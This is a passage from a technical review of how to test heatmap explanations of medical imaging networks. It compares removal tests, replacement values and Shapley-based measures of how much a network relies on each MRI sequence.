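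Rong and colleagues call the resulting test, which needs no retraining, ROAD (Remove and Debias). To check the test, they ranked heatmap methods with and without retraining and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical. The correlation was 0.84 when they removed the most important pixels first and 0.94 when they removed the least important first.

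Imputation can restore what the tester meant to remove. If a voxel with a value of 62 lies between neighbours of 60 and 64, its replacement is also about 62. A larger hole in the middle of a bright tumour is filled with bright values, because the tissue around it is bright. Imputation also works within one sequence, so the same feature remains visible in the others.

Generative models can fill larger holes with realistic detail, a technique called inpainting. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) does this for photographs with a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. For brain scans, the obvious equivalent is a generator that fills the hole with healthy tissue.

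A generator trained on patients with tumours might draw the tumour back in, since the oedema around the hole suggests a tumour. Training it only on healthy brains makes this less likely but changes what the test measures. Suppose the generator replaces the rim on T1C with healthy tissue and the tester leaves FLAIR unchanged. The scan now shows an abnormal area that takes up no contrast, which is typical of a lower-grade glioma. The network's confidence in "high-grade" may then fall partly because the replacement added evidence for a lower grade, not just because it removed evidence for a high one.

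The replacement voxels must also be consistent across the four sequences. A generator that uses T2 and FLAIR to fill in missing voxels in T1C may reconstruct the feature that the tester removed, while one that ignores them may produce combinations across sequences that no patient would have. Late in the test, when most of the scan is missing, the network's input is almost entirely generated.

*Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) perturbs the image by an adjustable amount instead of removing features. It argues that large alterations often make poor heatmaps look better than good ones, and that this depends on how much of the image has changed. Small changes keep a scan realistic, but they can miss an important feature when the network's score has saturated, as plain gradients can.

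### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues dealt with unfamiliar inputs by training new networks on them. Their test, ROAR (Remove And Retrain), computes a heatmap for every training and test image and replaces the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the mean value. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Hooker and colleagues repeated this at 30, 50, 70 and 90%, with five networks per level. The new networks had learned that the mean value carries no information, so a fall in accuracy was much more likely to reflect lost evidence.

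Training a separate network for each combination of method, removal level and run takes a lot of computation. Eighteen heatmap methods, five levels and five runs require 450 networks for each dataset. Testing the sixteen methods on the glioma task at nine levels with five random seeds would require 720 three-dimensional networks.

A more fundamental objection is that retraining tests a different network from the one that produced the heatmap. Suppose a network grades gliomas using only the rim on T1C, and its heatmap correctly highlights it. The tester removes the rim from every scan and trains a new network, which learns to grade from FLAIR and T2 instead. Accuracy hardly falls, so the heatmap gets a poor score even though it is faithful. The tester has learned that the other sequences contain enough information for the task, but not whether the original network used them.

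Hooker and colleagues discuss this limitation and argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network. If accuracy doesn't fall, the inputs may have been useless or redundant. Testing several levels of removal can reveal redundancy, because accuracy drops suddenly once the last copy of the information is gone.

An experiment by Hooker and colleagues with artificial data shows that the two questions can have different answers. Each case had sixteen features, only four of which carried a signal about the label, and they deliberately ranked the other twelve first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if this ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until all twelve were gone. They concluded that testing without retraining gives the wrong answer.

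But the original model did use the twelve features. All sixteen shared a common source of noise, and the model used the twelve to subtract it. With enough data, the model's weights are proportional to

$$a-\frac{a\cdot d}{d\cdot d+0.01}\,d$$

where $a$ lists how strongly each feature carries the signal and $d$ how strongly it carries the shared noise. For the twelve features the first term is zero, but the second usually isn't. The retrained model could do without them because the four remaining features were enough to cancel the noise.

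Something similar could happen with MRI. Bleeding can be bright on both T1 and T1C, whereas contrast uptake is bright only on T1C. A network might therefore subtract T1 from T1C to detect uptake. T1 shows no uptake by itself, but this network's output would depend on it, so a faithful heatmap should highlight T1.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that a heatmap can get a better ROAR score after losing all information about the model. In its example, each image has two pixels with random values, and the first pixel alone determines the label. Half of the heatmaps rank the first pixel higher and half the second, depending on the model. After the higher-ranked pixel is removed, a retrained network gets 50% accuracy if that pixel was the first, because it can only guess, and 100% if it was the second, for an average of 75%. Replacing every heatmap with one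 that always ranks the first pixel higher lowers the average to 50%. ROAR counts this drop as an improvement, even though the heatmap is now the same for every model.

Retraining also lets the network learn from the shape of the hole left by the removed voxels. High-grade gliomas tend to have a more irregular outline, so if a heatmap follows the tumour closely, removing the highlighted voxels leaves a more irregular hole. The retrained network could then predict the grade from the hole's shape. Rong and colleagues identified this kind of leak, which is one reason ROAD fills the removed voxels less conspicuously.

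ROAR is therefore better suited to questions about a dataset, such as whether a tumour can still be graded from scans once its rim is removed. A hospital that wants to know whether a heatmap describes its installed network needs a test that leaves the network's weights unchanged.

### Attention masking and the breast MRI study

With a transformer, a tester can remove part of an image without putting anything in its place. To hide a patch, the tester sets its attention weight to zero, and the other weights grow so that they still add up to 1. If three patches have weights of .5, .3 and .2, hiding the first raises the other weights to .6 and .4 without changing the intensities of those patches.

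Poolpol and colleagues compared attention masking with three fixed replacement values on breast MRI. Each of their 1,022 samples showed one breast and was labelled as no lesion, benign or malignant. They used 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. One part of their model encoded each slice and a second combined the slices.

The model's inputs had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. "Black" meant a value of −10 and "white" a value of +10, both outside the range of the test images. The third fixed value was the lowest intensity in each image. The group removed patches in steps of 5% and measured the area under the confidence curve, where a smaller area is better.

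They tested seven heatmap methods. Five give a separate map for each diagnosis: Grad-CAM, its variant HiResCAM, and three methods that combine attention weights with gradients (Grad-SAM, GMAR and Gradient Attention Rollout). The other two, Last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout, use only attention weights. The table gives results for the first five, with one of GMAR's two versions.

| Removal order | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
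|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | .355 | .409 | .476 | .512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | .346 | .342 | .327 | .336 |
| Grad-CAM | .347 | .332 | .323 | .336 |
| Grad-SAM | .352 | .373 | .377 | .412 |
| GMAR | .355 | .369 | .376 | .412 |
| HiResCAM | .358 | .383 | .388 | .417 |

With black masking, the best method beat random removal by only .009, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped (.340–.353 and .348–.363). With attention masking, the difference was .176. The difference was probably so small with black masking because black patches disrupted the model almost immediately, wherever they were. The confidences for the three diagnoses add up to 1, so a model that gives every damaged scan the same output has an average confidence of about .333 across the three classes. All the areas for black masking are close to that value, so even a good heatmap could hardly be distinguished from random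 removal.

Poolpol and colleagues regard attention masking as the most principled of the four schemes, but replacing patches with the lowest intensity worked nearly as well, with a difference of .153 between random removal and the best method. Much of the trouble with black masking therefore seems to come from its extreme value of −10, which testers who use convolutional networks can avoid.

The group also concludes that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement, but the table supports a more modest conclusion. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout take the top two places under all four schemes, never more than .010 apart. The replacement mostly changes how far the methods are from random removal and from each other. The order at the bottom is less certain, partly because the article gives GMAR's area for attention masking as .412 in one table and .445 in another.

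The order of the top two methods also depended on other choices. Gradient Attention Rollout did slightly better than Grad-CAM over the first 30% of removal (.110 against .117), but slightly worse on insertion (.621 against .637, with .505 for a random order). These differences are also small compared with their uncertainty.

### Comparing class-specific and class-agnostic maps

The maps of the two attention-only methods don't depend on the diagnosis, which puts these methods at a disadvantage in a test that measures confidence in one diagnosis. Poolpol and colleagues therefore made class-agnostic versions of the other five methods by averaging each method's maps over the three diagnoses. They used the absolute values of the gradients so that evidence for one diagnosis would not cancel evidence against another.

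With attention masking, the leading methods lost most of their advantage. The deletion area rose from .336 to .475 for Grad-CAM, close to the .512 for random removal, and from .336 to .409 for Gradient Attention Rollout. It was .407 for Last-layer Attention and .413 for Attention Rollout. Grad-SAM had the best class-agnostic map, at .403.

So part of the original lead seems to come from knowing which diagnosis to explain. However, averaging three maps and dropping the signs may have worsened Grad-CAM's results in particular, and the group doesn't claim this is the best way to build a class-agnostic map. The comparison shows that the two kinds of map need separate rankings, but it can't measure how good Grad-CAM's underlying mechanism is.

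The model classified only 57% of the test samples correctly. It was better at separating malignant cases from the rest, with an area under the ROC curve of .81, but it found only 53% of them. A heatmap can be faithful to a poor model, as Poolpol and colleagues point out, but a model that starts with low confidence has less confidence to lose when features are removed, and a stronger model might rely on different features. The study tested one network on one task, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for other models. The harm done by unfamiliar fill values probably does extend to other models, since Hooker and colleagues found it in a much more accurate network.

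In multi-sequence MRI, attention masking can hide one sequence alone only if each sequence has its own patches. If the transformer stacks the sequences as channels, each patch contains all of them, and masking a patch removes T1, T1C, T2 and FLAIR together. A transformer trained on complete scans may also behave oddly when only a few patches are left.

### A heatmap's shape can change its score

Some heatmaps highlight a few connected areas, while others highlight scattered points. In the glioma study, LIME, Shapley Value Sampling, Kernel SHAP and Feature Ablation gave each superpixel a single score, so their maps were blocky. Removing the top 10% of voxels ranked by such a map cuts a few solid pieces out of the image.

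Jin and colleagues describe the baseline for ΔAUPC only as a random permutation of the heatmap. This probably means they shuffled individual voxels. If so, ΔAUPC compares removing contiguous regions with removing scattered voxels, and part of the score might reflect the heatmap's compactness.

Song and colleagues measured how much shape can matter. Using photographs of 200 bird species, they removed either random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area, and then retrained the network:

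| Share removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | .756 | .659 |
| 30% | .727 | .438 |
| 50% | .710 | .282 |
| 70% | .677 | .171 |
| 90% | .620 | .053 |

Neither order used any information about the model, yet the rectangle looks like an excellent heatmap compared with the scattered pixels. The area between the two curves from 10% to 90% is about .31. A network can use neighbouring pixels to recover the information lost in scattered holes, but a rectangle can cover the whole bird.

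The group then smoothed real heatmaps with simple filters that had no access to the model. A Gaussian filter improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that spreads each local maximum improved it in 74. The ROAD score improved in 78 and 76 comparisons, respectively. Among the unsmoothed heatmaps, blurriness alone accounted for 82–95% of the variation in retrained accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share removed. Smoothing a heatmap to make it easier to look at could therefore improve its score without making it more faithful.

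ROAD probably has this problem because it fills in removed voxels from their neighbours. This nearly restores an isolated voxel, so removing scattered voxels does little damage, but it can't recover the original detail in the middle of a large hole.

If the tester neither retrains nor imputes, scattered holes could reduce the model's performance either more or less than compact ones. They leave more information in the scan, but their many artificial edges may disrupt the network more. In the glioma study, the blocky LIME and Shapley Value Sampling maps were among the best, but compactness can't explain the whole ranking, because the Guided Backpropagation maps, which score each voxel separately, were also among the best.

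A fairer baseline would keep the heatmap's shape and change only its location. One option is to shift the whole map by a random distance, keeping it inside the brain. Call the shifted map $H_s$. ΔAUPC then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{AUPC}(H_b)-\mathrm{AUPC}(H_s)}_{\text{shape}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{AUPC}(H_s)-\mathrm{AUPC}(H)}_{\text{location}}$$

Suppose the areas are .70 for the shuffled map, .60 for the shifted map and .52 for the real one. ΔAUPC is .18, but only .08 of it comes from highlighting the right place. The other .10 comes from the map's shape. The shape part can be negative if scattered holes disrupt the network more than solid ones do. The tester should average over many shifts, because a short shift may leave much of the map on the tumour.

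Another patient's heatmap is also a useful baseline if the two brains are aligned. It has a realistic shape and avoids the empty space around the head, so the patient's own heatmap can beat it only by containing information specific to that patient. This comparison is strict when tumours tend to occur in similar places. For gliomas on one side of the brain, another option is a mirror image of the patient's own heatmap, which would usually fall on healthy tissue of the same kind.

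On multi-sequence scans, the tester can also keep every location and swap the maps between sequences, for example by giving T1C's map to T2. If the score doesn't change, it didn't depend on which sequences the heatmap highlighted.

None of these baselines shows whether the heatmap depends on the model. To test this, Hooker and colleagues used an edge filter, which highlights outlines in the image without using the network. On brain scans, T1C brightness could serve the same purpose, since it highlights much of a tumour's active rim. A heatmap that does no better than T1C brightness may only be marking bright tissue.

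### Choosing a scheme and checking it with a second

Before ranking any heatmaps, the tester can check how disruptive a replacement value is by applying it to a small patch of healthy tissue far from the tumour in each patient. If the network's confidence falls sharply, either the network uses that tissue or the replacement itself disturbs the network. Trying several values on the same patches helps separate these explanations, because a fall that occurs with black but not with the brain's mean intensity is probably caused by the black.

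For a convolutional network on multi-sequence MRI, noisy linear imputation within each sequence is a reasonable first choice, with a shape-preserving baseline. The mean of each sequence's brain voxels is a simple second choice. For a transformer, attention masking is the natural first choice if the tester wants to remove all sequences at a position, but testing individual sequences usually requires a replacement value as well. Inpainting is worth the effort when the tester wants to know how the prediction would change if a particular region were healthy.

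The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) compares the rankings that ROAR, ROAD, deletion and insertion produce and finds that they usually differ. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong heatmap that outscored leading methods on existing measures.

Testers should therefore report rankings under at least two replacement schemes with different weaknesses. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which introduces a heatmap method for photographs, reports rankings under both mean replacement and ROAD's imputation. Black and white masking both create flat, extreme patches, so agreement between rankings under those two schemes is weaker evidence than agreement between rankings under a fixed value and imputation.

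It also helps to report each method's distance from its baseline under both schemes, with confidence intervals, because a ranking alone can hide weak results. In the breast MRI study, black masking and attention masking ranked the methods in broadly the same order, but with black masking even the best heatmap was barely distinguishable from a random removal order.

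## Measuring how much a model relies on each MRI sequence

A removal test on a four-sequence scan gives a single score that reflects both whether the heatmap assigns importance to the right sequences and whether it highlights the right places within them. To check the first separately, the tester must measure, without using the heatmap, how much the network relies on each of T1, T1C, T2 and FLAIR. The usual way is to blank out whole sequences and measure the network's performance.

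### Leaving out one sequence at a time

The simplest version blanks one sequence and keeps the other three. If $v(\mathcal{M})$ is the network's performance with the full set of sequences $\mathcal{M}$, the leave-one-out importance of sequence $m$ is

$$\Delta_m = v(\mathcal{M}) - v(\mathcal{M}\setminus\{m\})$$

*Probing and Inducing Clinical Modality Grounding in Brain Tumor Segmentation* (Kumar and Aggarwal, 2026) applied this to networks that outline gliomas. It measured performance with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the network's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of their sizes, so a perfect match scores 1. Setting T1C to zero lowered the Dice score of one network, VT-UNet, by .62 on the tumour core, which is the tumour without the surrounding oedema. The network's Dice score on intact validation scans was about .89, so without T1C it mostly failed to find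 the core.

The pair then added connections that let VT-UNet mix features differently for each scan. Removing T1C from this version's input lowered its score by .72. They interpret the larger drop as closer agreement with radiologists, who also use T1C for this region, but it could also mean that the new version makes less use of backup evidence in the other sequences.

An important sequence can also look useless when another sequence shows the same evidence. If T2 and FLAIR both show the oedema, the network's performance may barely drop when either one is missing, so both get an importance near zero. The tester can discover this only by blanking both together.

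### The modality Shapley value

Jin and colleagues measured performance on every subset of the sequences. Imagine starting with a blank scan and adding the sequences one at a time. The improvement when T1C arrives depends on which sequences are already there, so the modality Shapley value averages it over all possible orders:

$$\varphi_m=\sum_{c\subseteq\mathcal{M}\setminus\{m\}}\frac{|c|!\,(M-|c|-1)!}{M!}\,\big(v(c\cup\{m\})-v(c)\big)$$

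$M$ is the number of sequences, $c$ is a subset that doesn't include $m$, and $|c|$ is its size. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the sequences in $c$ come before $m$.

Suppose a scan has only T1C and FLAIR, and accuracy is .50 with neither, .80 with T1C alone, .70 with FLAIR alone and .90 with both. If T1C is added first, it adds .30 and FLAIR then adds .10. If FLAIR is added first, it adds .20 and T1C then adds .20. Each sequence's Shapley value is the average of its two gains, which is .25 for T1C and .15 for FLAIR. Shapley values always sum to the total gain from having every sequence, here .40.

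With four sequences there are 16 subsets. The table extends the example to all of them and pairs each subset without T1C with the same subset plus T1C:

| Other sequences present | Accuracy without T1C | Accuracy with T1C | Gain | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .50 | .80 | .30 | 1/4 |
| T1 | .52 | .82 | .30 | 1/12 |
| T2 | .62 | .84 | .22 | 1/12 |
| FLAIR | .70 | .90 | .20 | 1/12 |
| T1, T2 | .64 | .85 | .21 | 1/12 |
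| T1, FLAIR | .70 | .90 | .20 | 1/12 |
| T2, FLAIR | .72 | .90 | .18 | 1/12 |
| T1, T2, FLAIR | .72 | .90 | .18 | 1/4 |

Multiplying each gain by its weight and adding the results gives T1C a value of .229. The same 16 accuracies give .113 for FLAIR, .049 for T2 and .009 for T1, and the four values again total .40. Leaving out one sequence at a time would have given .18 for T1C, .05 for FLAIR and 0 for T2 and T1, even though T2 raises accuracy by .12 when it is the only sequence.

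For brain MRI with four sequences, the calculation takes only 16 model runs per patient, or 80 with five models, compared with up to 880 for the removal test. Each subset of sequences needs its own run, so the number of runs doubles with every added sequence and reaches 256 per patient for a protocol with eight.

One drawback of Shapley values is that a quarter of each value comes from comparing a blank scan with one that has a single sequence. A network trained on complete scans has never encountered either kind of input and would rarely receive one in a hospital. Leave-one-out importance misses overlap between sequences, but it alters the scans least.

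### Accuracy, AUC or Dice, and what fills an absent sequence

Jin and colleagues used accuracy on the test set as $v$. The values sum to the difference in accuracy between the complete and the blank scan, so they depend on how the network classifies a blank scan, as ΔAUPC does.

A useful sequence can even get a negative value. Suppose 80% of patients have high-grade tumours and the network classifies the blank scan as high-grade, for an accuracy of .80. With only T2 added, the network can partly distinguish the grades, but its accuracy falls to .70. AUC avoids this problem because it is always .5 on identical blank scans.

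For networks that outline tumours, Dice gives each patient a score between 0 and 1, so each patient can have their own Shapley values. Ren, Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Here Comes the Explanation*, calculated these values for 1,351 patients with brain tumours. They also used HD95, which measures how far the predicted outline is from the true one, in millimetres, ignoring the worst 5% of points. A lower HD95 is better, so a useful sequence gets a negative Shapley value. HD95 is undefined when the network finds no tumour, which is likely on a nearly blank scan, so the tester has to choose a penalty for those cases.

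The absent sequences also need a replacement value, which carries the same risks as in a removal test. Jin and colleagues used zero. Kumar and Aggarwal also used zero, but they first shifted each sequence to a mean of zero, so zero represented its average intensity. Ren and colleagues don't state what they used, which makes their results hard to reproduce.

### Redundancy and synergy between sequences

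Two networks can have the same Shapley values and use the sequences in opposite ways. Suppose the first network needs only one of T1C and FLAIR, whichever is available, while the second can do nothing without both:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with neither | .50 | .50 |
| Accuracy with T1C alone | .90 | .50 |
| Accuracy with FLAIR alone | .90 | .50 |
| Accuracy with both | .90 | .90 |
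| Shapley value of each sequence | .20 | .20 |
| Drop when either is left out | 0 | .40 |
| Interaction | −.40 | +.40 |

The sequences are redundant in the first network, so whichever is added first adds .40 and the other adds nothing. In the second network they are synergistic, and the .40 appears only when the second sequence is added. Averaged over the two orders, each sequence adds .20 in both networks. Leaving out one sequence at a time distinguishes the networks, but the resulting drops can't be read as shares of the total gain, which is .40 for both. The drops sum to 0 for the first network and .80 for the second.

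The last row shows how much more the two sequences contribute together than separately:

$$I_{12}=v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing)$$

A negative interaction means the sequences overlap, and a positive one means they depend on each other. In the earlier example with accuracies of .50, .80, .70 and .90, the interaction is −.10, so T1C and FLAIR overlap slightly.

On a four-sequence scan, the interaction between T1C and FLAIR can depend on whether T1 and T2 are present. The standard way to handle this is the Shapley interaction index, which takes a weighted average of the interaction over the four combinations of T1 and T2. The combinations with neither or both present get a weight of 1/3 each, and those with only one get 1/6 each. In the 16-subset example, the interaction is −.10 with neither, −.10 with only T1, −.04 with only T2 and −.03 with both, for a weighted average of about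 −.07.

An average can still hide cases where two sequences overlap against one background but depend on each other against another. All these measures are calculated from the same 16 numbers, so it seems best to publish those numbers.

### What this model uses and what a retrained model could manage with

Chopra and Kurt (2026), in *Partial Information Decomposition as a Multi-Contrast 3D MRI Selection Strategy*, compared how much one network relied on its sequences with how well other networks performed without them. They trained a small 3D network to outline oedema, enhancing tumour and dead tissue from all four sequences, then computed Shapley values on 28 test patients. They replaced absent sequences with the training set's mean intensity inside the brain and zero outside it.

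FLAIR had the highest value, .336 (95% confidence interval .298–.374), followed by T1C at .258 (.203–.311). The network's Dice with all four sequences was .687, so if it scored close to zero on a blank scan, T1 and T2 together contributed only about .09. The interaction between T1C and FLAIR was .307 (.241–.373), the largest of the six pairs. The network seems to have needed both sequences to outline either the oedema or the enhancing tumour well, since the interaction would have been near zero if FLAIR had supported only the oedema outline and T1C only the enhancing tumour outline.

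The study also included ten more networks, trained on one or two sequences each. The five best of the eleven were:

| Sequences used in training | Average Dice | Dice for oedema |
|---|---|---|
| All four | .687 | .550 |
| T1C, FLAIR | .676 | .570 |
| T1C, T2 | .650 | .520 |
| T1C | .589 | .534 |
| T1, T1C | .587 | .488 |

FLAIR was the most important sequence to the full network, yet a network trained on only T1C and T2 did almost as well. The best single-sequence network used T1C. Even for oedema, which FLAIR shows most clearly, T1C alone gave a Dice of .534, against .550 with all four sequences. So the value of .336 means that the full network relied heavily on FLAIR, although the other sequences contained much of the same information.

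The interaction also seems to reverse. For separately trained networks, it would be .676 − .589 − $v$(FLAIR), taking the score for a blank scan as zero. This is positive only if a network trained on FLAIR alone scores below .087, which is very unlikely. The two sequences therefore give a new network overlapping information, while the existing network depends on having both. Part of that dependence may come from the test, because a network that fails whenever any sequence is blank will appear to use all of them in synergy.

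A larger study shows a similar gap between reliance and need. In *GlioMODA*, Canisius, Buchner and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network for each of twelve combinations of sequences and tested them on 219 patients. For enhancing tumour, the network trained on T1C and FLAIR came within .002 of the median Dice of the network trained on all four sequences, and the one trained on T1C alone came within .004. The networks trained without T1C lost .171 to .199. That loss is substantial, as expected for a region that T1C is meant to reveal, but it is far smaller than the .62 that VT-UNet lost on the tumour core when Kumar and Aggarwal blanked T1C. Both studies used the BraTS 2021 collection of glioma scans, but their networks and tumour regions differed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

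As with removal tests, a heatmap is judged against the importance values of each MRI sequence measured on the existing network. The retrained networks are more useful to a hospital that wants to shorten its MRI protocol.

### Measuring overlap before training any model

Chopra and Kurt's main aim was to predict the best pair of sequences without training a network for each. They used partial information decomposition, which divides what two sequences reveal about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. Write $I(A;Y)$ for the mutual information between sequence $A$ and target $Y$, which is how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. In the version they used, the parts are

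$$R=\min\{I(A;Y),\,I(B;Y)\}$$

$$U_A=I(A;Y)-R,\qquad U_B=I(B;Y)-R$$

$$S=I(A,B;Y)-R-U_A-U_B$$

If two sequences each provide the same one bit of information, $R$ is 1 and $S$ is 0. If neither provides any information alone but together they provide one bit, $R$ is 0 and $S$ is 1. The decomposition therefore distinguishes these two cases, even though their Shapley values are equal.

Estimating mutual information from whole scans would require far too much data, so the two researchers simplified the scans. They took 128 small patches from each training scan, used a network to compress each patch to 32 numbers, and sorted the results into 16 types per sequence. The target was how much of the patch a given tumour region filled, grouped into four levels. They scored each pair of sequences by adding its joint information to half of the unique and synergistic parts, then averaged the scores over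 the three regions, with more weight on the rarer ones.

T1C with FLAIR had the highest score (.963) and was also the best pair after training. The rest of the ranking was less reliable. T1 with T1C came last of the six pairs before training and third after it. The correlation between the two rankings was .60, which is not statistically significant with only six pairs ($p$ = .208).

The formula for $R$ is also crude. Suppose each sequence provides one bit that the other lacks, so that together they provide two. Each should have one bit of unique information, but the formula gives one bit of redundancy and one of synergy. Under this definition, the less informative sequence of a pair never has unique information.

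In an earlier paper, *Synthesis-Based Imaging-Differentiation Representation Learning for Multi-Sequence 3D/4D MRI*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2023) measured how distinctive each sequence was without using the diagnosis. They trained a network to turn any sequence into any other, treated a sequence as distinctive if the network couldn't reproduce it from the others, and mapped where the synthetic image differed most from the real one. T1C is an obvious candidate, since no other sequence shows where the contrast agent has leaked. But random noise can't be reproduced either, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the unique content is useful for diagnosis.

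All of these measures describe the images, not a particular network. A tester can use them to check whether T2 and FLAIR overlap, in which case leave-one-out importance is likely to understate both, but can't use them to tell which of the two the network uses.

### Tracking the output instead of performance

Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025), in *What are You Looking at?*, measured how much the network's output changes when part of a modality is missing, whether or not the change makes the prediction worse. They divide modality $i$ into $h_i$ pieces, such as patches of an image or words of a report, and hide one piece at a time:

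$$d_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_{l=1}^{h_i}\big\lVert p_0^k-p_{i,l}^k\big\rVert_1,\qquad m_i=\frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}$$

Here $p_0^k$ is the network's output for patient $k$ with everything visible, and $p_{i,l}^k$ is the output with piece $l$ of modality $i$ hidden. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes over all the outputs. The contribution $m_i$ is modality $i$'s share of the total change.

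Measuring the change in a model's output can give a very different result from measuring the change in its performance. Suppose blanking FLAIR turns ten correct predictions into wrong ones and ten wrong predictions into correct ones. Accuracy doesn't change, so FLAIR seems unimportant, even though blanking it changed the predictions for twenty patients. Measuring the output detects these changes, and it can be done without knowing the correct diagnoses.

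The group tested networks that combined an image with a report or a table of patient data, and some relied almost entirely on one modality. One network predicted the time to relapse from a CT-based outline of a head or neck tumour and a table of nine facts about the patient. The image's contribution was .00 and the table's was 1.00. The network scored .605 on the concordance index, which is the share of patient pairs placed in the right order, where .5 is chance. The same type of image network scored .678 when trained on the image alone, so the image held useful information that the combined network ignored.

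In a similar network for chest X-rays, the written report accounted for 0.98 of the contribution, and in one for retinal photographs, the image accounted for 0.92. MRI sequences resemble each other far more than an X-ray resembles a report, so these results don't show how often an MRI network would depend on a single sequence.

The number of pieces each modality is divided into strongly affects the result. For one chest X-ray network, the image contributed .59 and the report .41 when the group hid one of 196 image patches or one word at a time. With 16 pieces per modality, as the group recommends, the image contributed .24 and the report .76. This happens partly because the formula sums the changes over all pieces, so dividing a modality more finely adds more terms. On multi-sequence MRI, the tester can avoid most of this problem by using the same patches for every sequence.

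Like leave-one-out importance, hiding pieces of one modality at a time can miss information that another modality duplicates. If T1C and FLAIR are fully redundant, hiding any patch of either doesn't change the model's output, so both contributions are zero. Gapp and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't model interactions.

Even so, the model's output is probably the better thing to measure when checking a heatmap, because a heatmap should show what led to a prediction even when the prediction is wrong. For one patient in the study by Ren and colleagues, T1C had a Shapley value of −.09 for the Swin-UNETR network, so adding T1C made the outline worse on average. The network clearly used T1C, and a faithful heatmap should show that.

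A tester can combine the two approaches by calculating Shapley values from the network's confidence in its original prediction. This calculation covers all 16 subsets, so it accounts for redundancy, and it gives each patient a separate set of values. If some sequences raise that confidence and others lower it, the tester can compare the absolute values.

### How far the values vary

Ren and colleagues trained four types of network five times each, each time on a different portion of the data. The four types had almost the same average Dice score, between .78 and .79, but they weighted the sequences differently. T1C and FLAIR were generally the most important, and Swin-UNETR relied more on T1 than a standard U-Net did.

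The size of that last difference varied widely between training runs. Swin-UNETR's average value for T1 was .02 to .03 higher than the U-Net's in one run and .15 to .16 higher in another (95% confidence intervals). The runs also had different test patients, which may explain some of the variation. The intervals are narrow because each run had about 270 test patients, but they apply only to the pair of networks trained in that run. A published Shapley value for a type of network is therefore a poor guide to the value for any particular trained network of that type.

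The article concludes that Swin-UNETR was the most consistent of the four networks across runs, but the support for this is thin. Tests rejected equal average values across the five runs for every combination of network, sequence and performance measure. Follow-up comparisons found differences between all pairs of runs except four, all for Swin-UNETR's T1C value.

*Clinical Interpretability of Deep Learning Segmentation Through Shapley-Derived Agreement and Uncertainty Metrics* (2025) uses this variation as a warning sign. For each patient, it ranks the four sequences by Shapley value in each of five training runs and calculates the variance of each sequence's rank. If T1C and FLAIR swap first and second place in two of the five runs and the other two sequences keep their ranks, T1C and FLAIR each have a variance of .30, and the average over all four sequences is .15. Patients with more variable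 rankings tended to have lower Dice scores, with correlations of −.58 for the U-Net and −.35 for Swin-UNETR after resampling to balance the many patients with stable rankings.

Some of this correlation probably comes from the arithmetic. The four values sum to the patient's gain in Dice, so if the network barely finds the tumour, all four are close to zero and small differences can change their order. Unstable rankings may therefore be a useful sign of a poor outline even if they are not evidence of how the network weighs its sequences.

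Two papers from 2026 attach formal uncertainty intervals to the Shapley values. In *Can You Trust Your Model?*, Ren, Low and colleagues (2026) asked what these values would be for the best possible glioma-outlining network of a given type. Among networks that fit the data about equally well, they searched for the ones that gave a sequence the highest and lowest values, and used those values as the ends of the interval. They found that using the spread across cross-validation runs instead can lead to misleading conclusions about whether a network agrees with clinical practice.

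Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, gave each patient a separate interval. Their value function is the reduction in prediction error from having a subset $S$ of the modalities:

$$v(S)=\ell(y,\hat\mu_\varnothing)-\ell\big(y,\hat\mu_S(x_S)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the error, $y$ is the true outcome, $\hat\mu_\varnothing$ is a prediction made without any modality, and $\hat\mu_S$ is a model trained on $S$ alone. The group computes the Shapley values for a set of patients not used in training, then estimates how the distribution of these values depends on each patient's characteristics. For a new patient, the 90% interval for one modality runs from the estimated 5th percentile to the estimated 95th. This is a form of conformal inference, which uses held-out cases to control how often intervals miss the true value.

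They applied the method to 557 people in an Alzheimer's study, predicting a cognitive score from two protein measurements and the thickness of the cortex on MRI. MRI made a significant contribution for women ($p$ = .0002) but not for men ($p$ = 1.00). Because the test is one-sided, a $p$-value of 1.00 means the estimated contribution for men was negative. The test also treats the estimates for different patients as independent, although they all come from the same fitted curve, so the $p$-values are probably too extreme.

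The first kind of interval concerns an ideal network and the second concerns models retrained for each subset, so neither describes the installed network that a heatmap is meant to explain. That network has fixed weights, so the main statistical uncertainty comes from which patients happened to be in the test set. The tester can estimate it by bootstrapping, which means drawing patients at random with replacement, recalculating the Shapley values, and repeating this thousands of times. Once the 16 outputs for each patient are stored, this needs no further model runs.

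The bootstrap also shows how stable the ranking of the sequences is, which matters because MI correlation compares heatmaps only with that ranking. If FLAIR ranks above T1C in only 60% of the bootstrap samples, a heatmap that ranks T1C higher shouldn't be penalized much.

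## Comparing a heatmap with the model's reliance on each sequence

When a heatmap covers several sequences, the total of its scores in each one ranks the sequences by importance. If the scores total 500 on T1C and 100 on FLAIR, the heatmap implies that the network relied more on T1C. The tester can compare this ranking with the network's measured reliance on each sequence.

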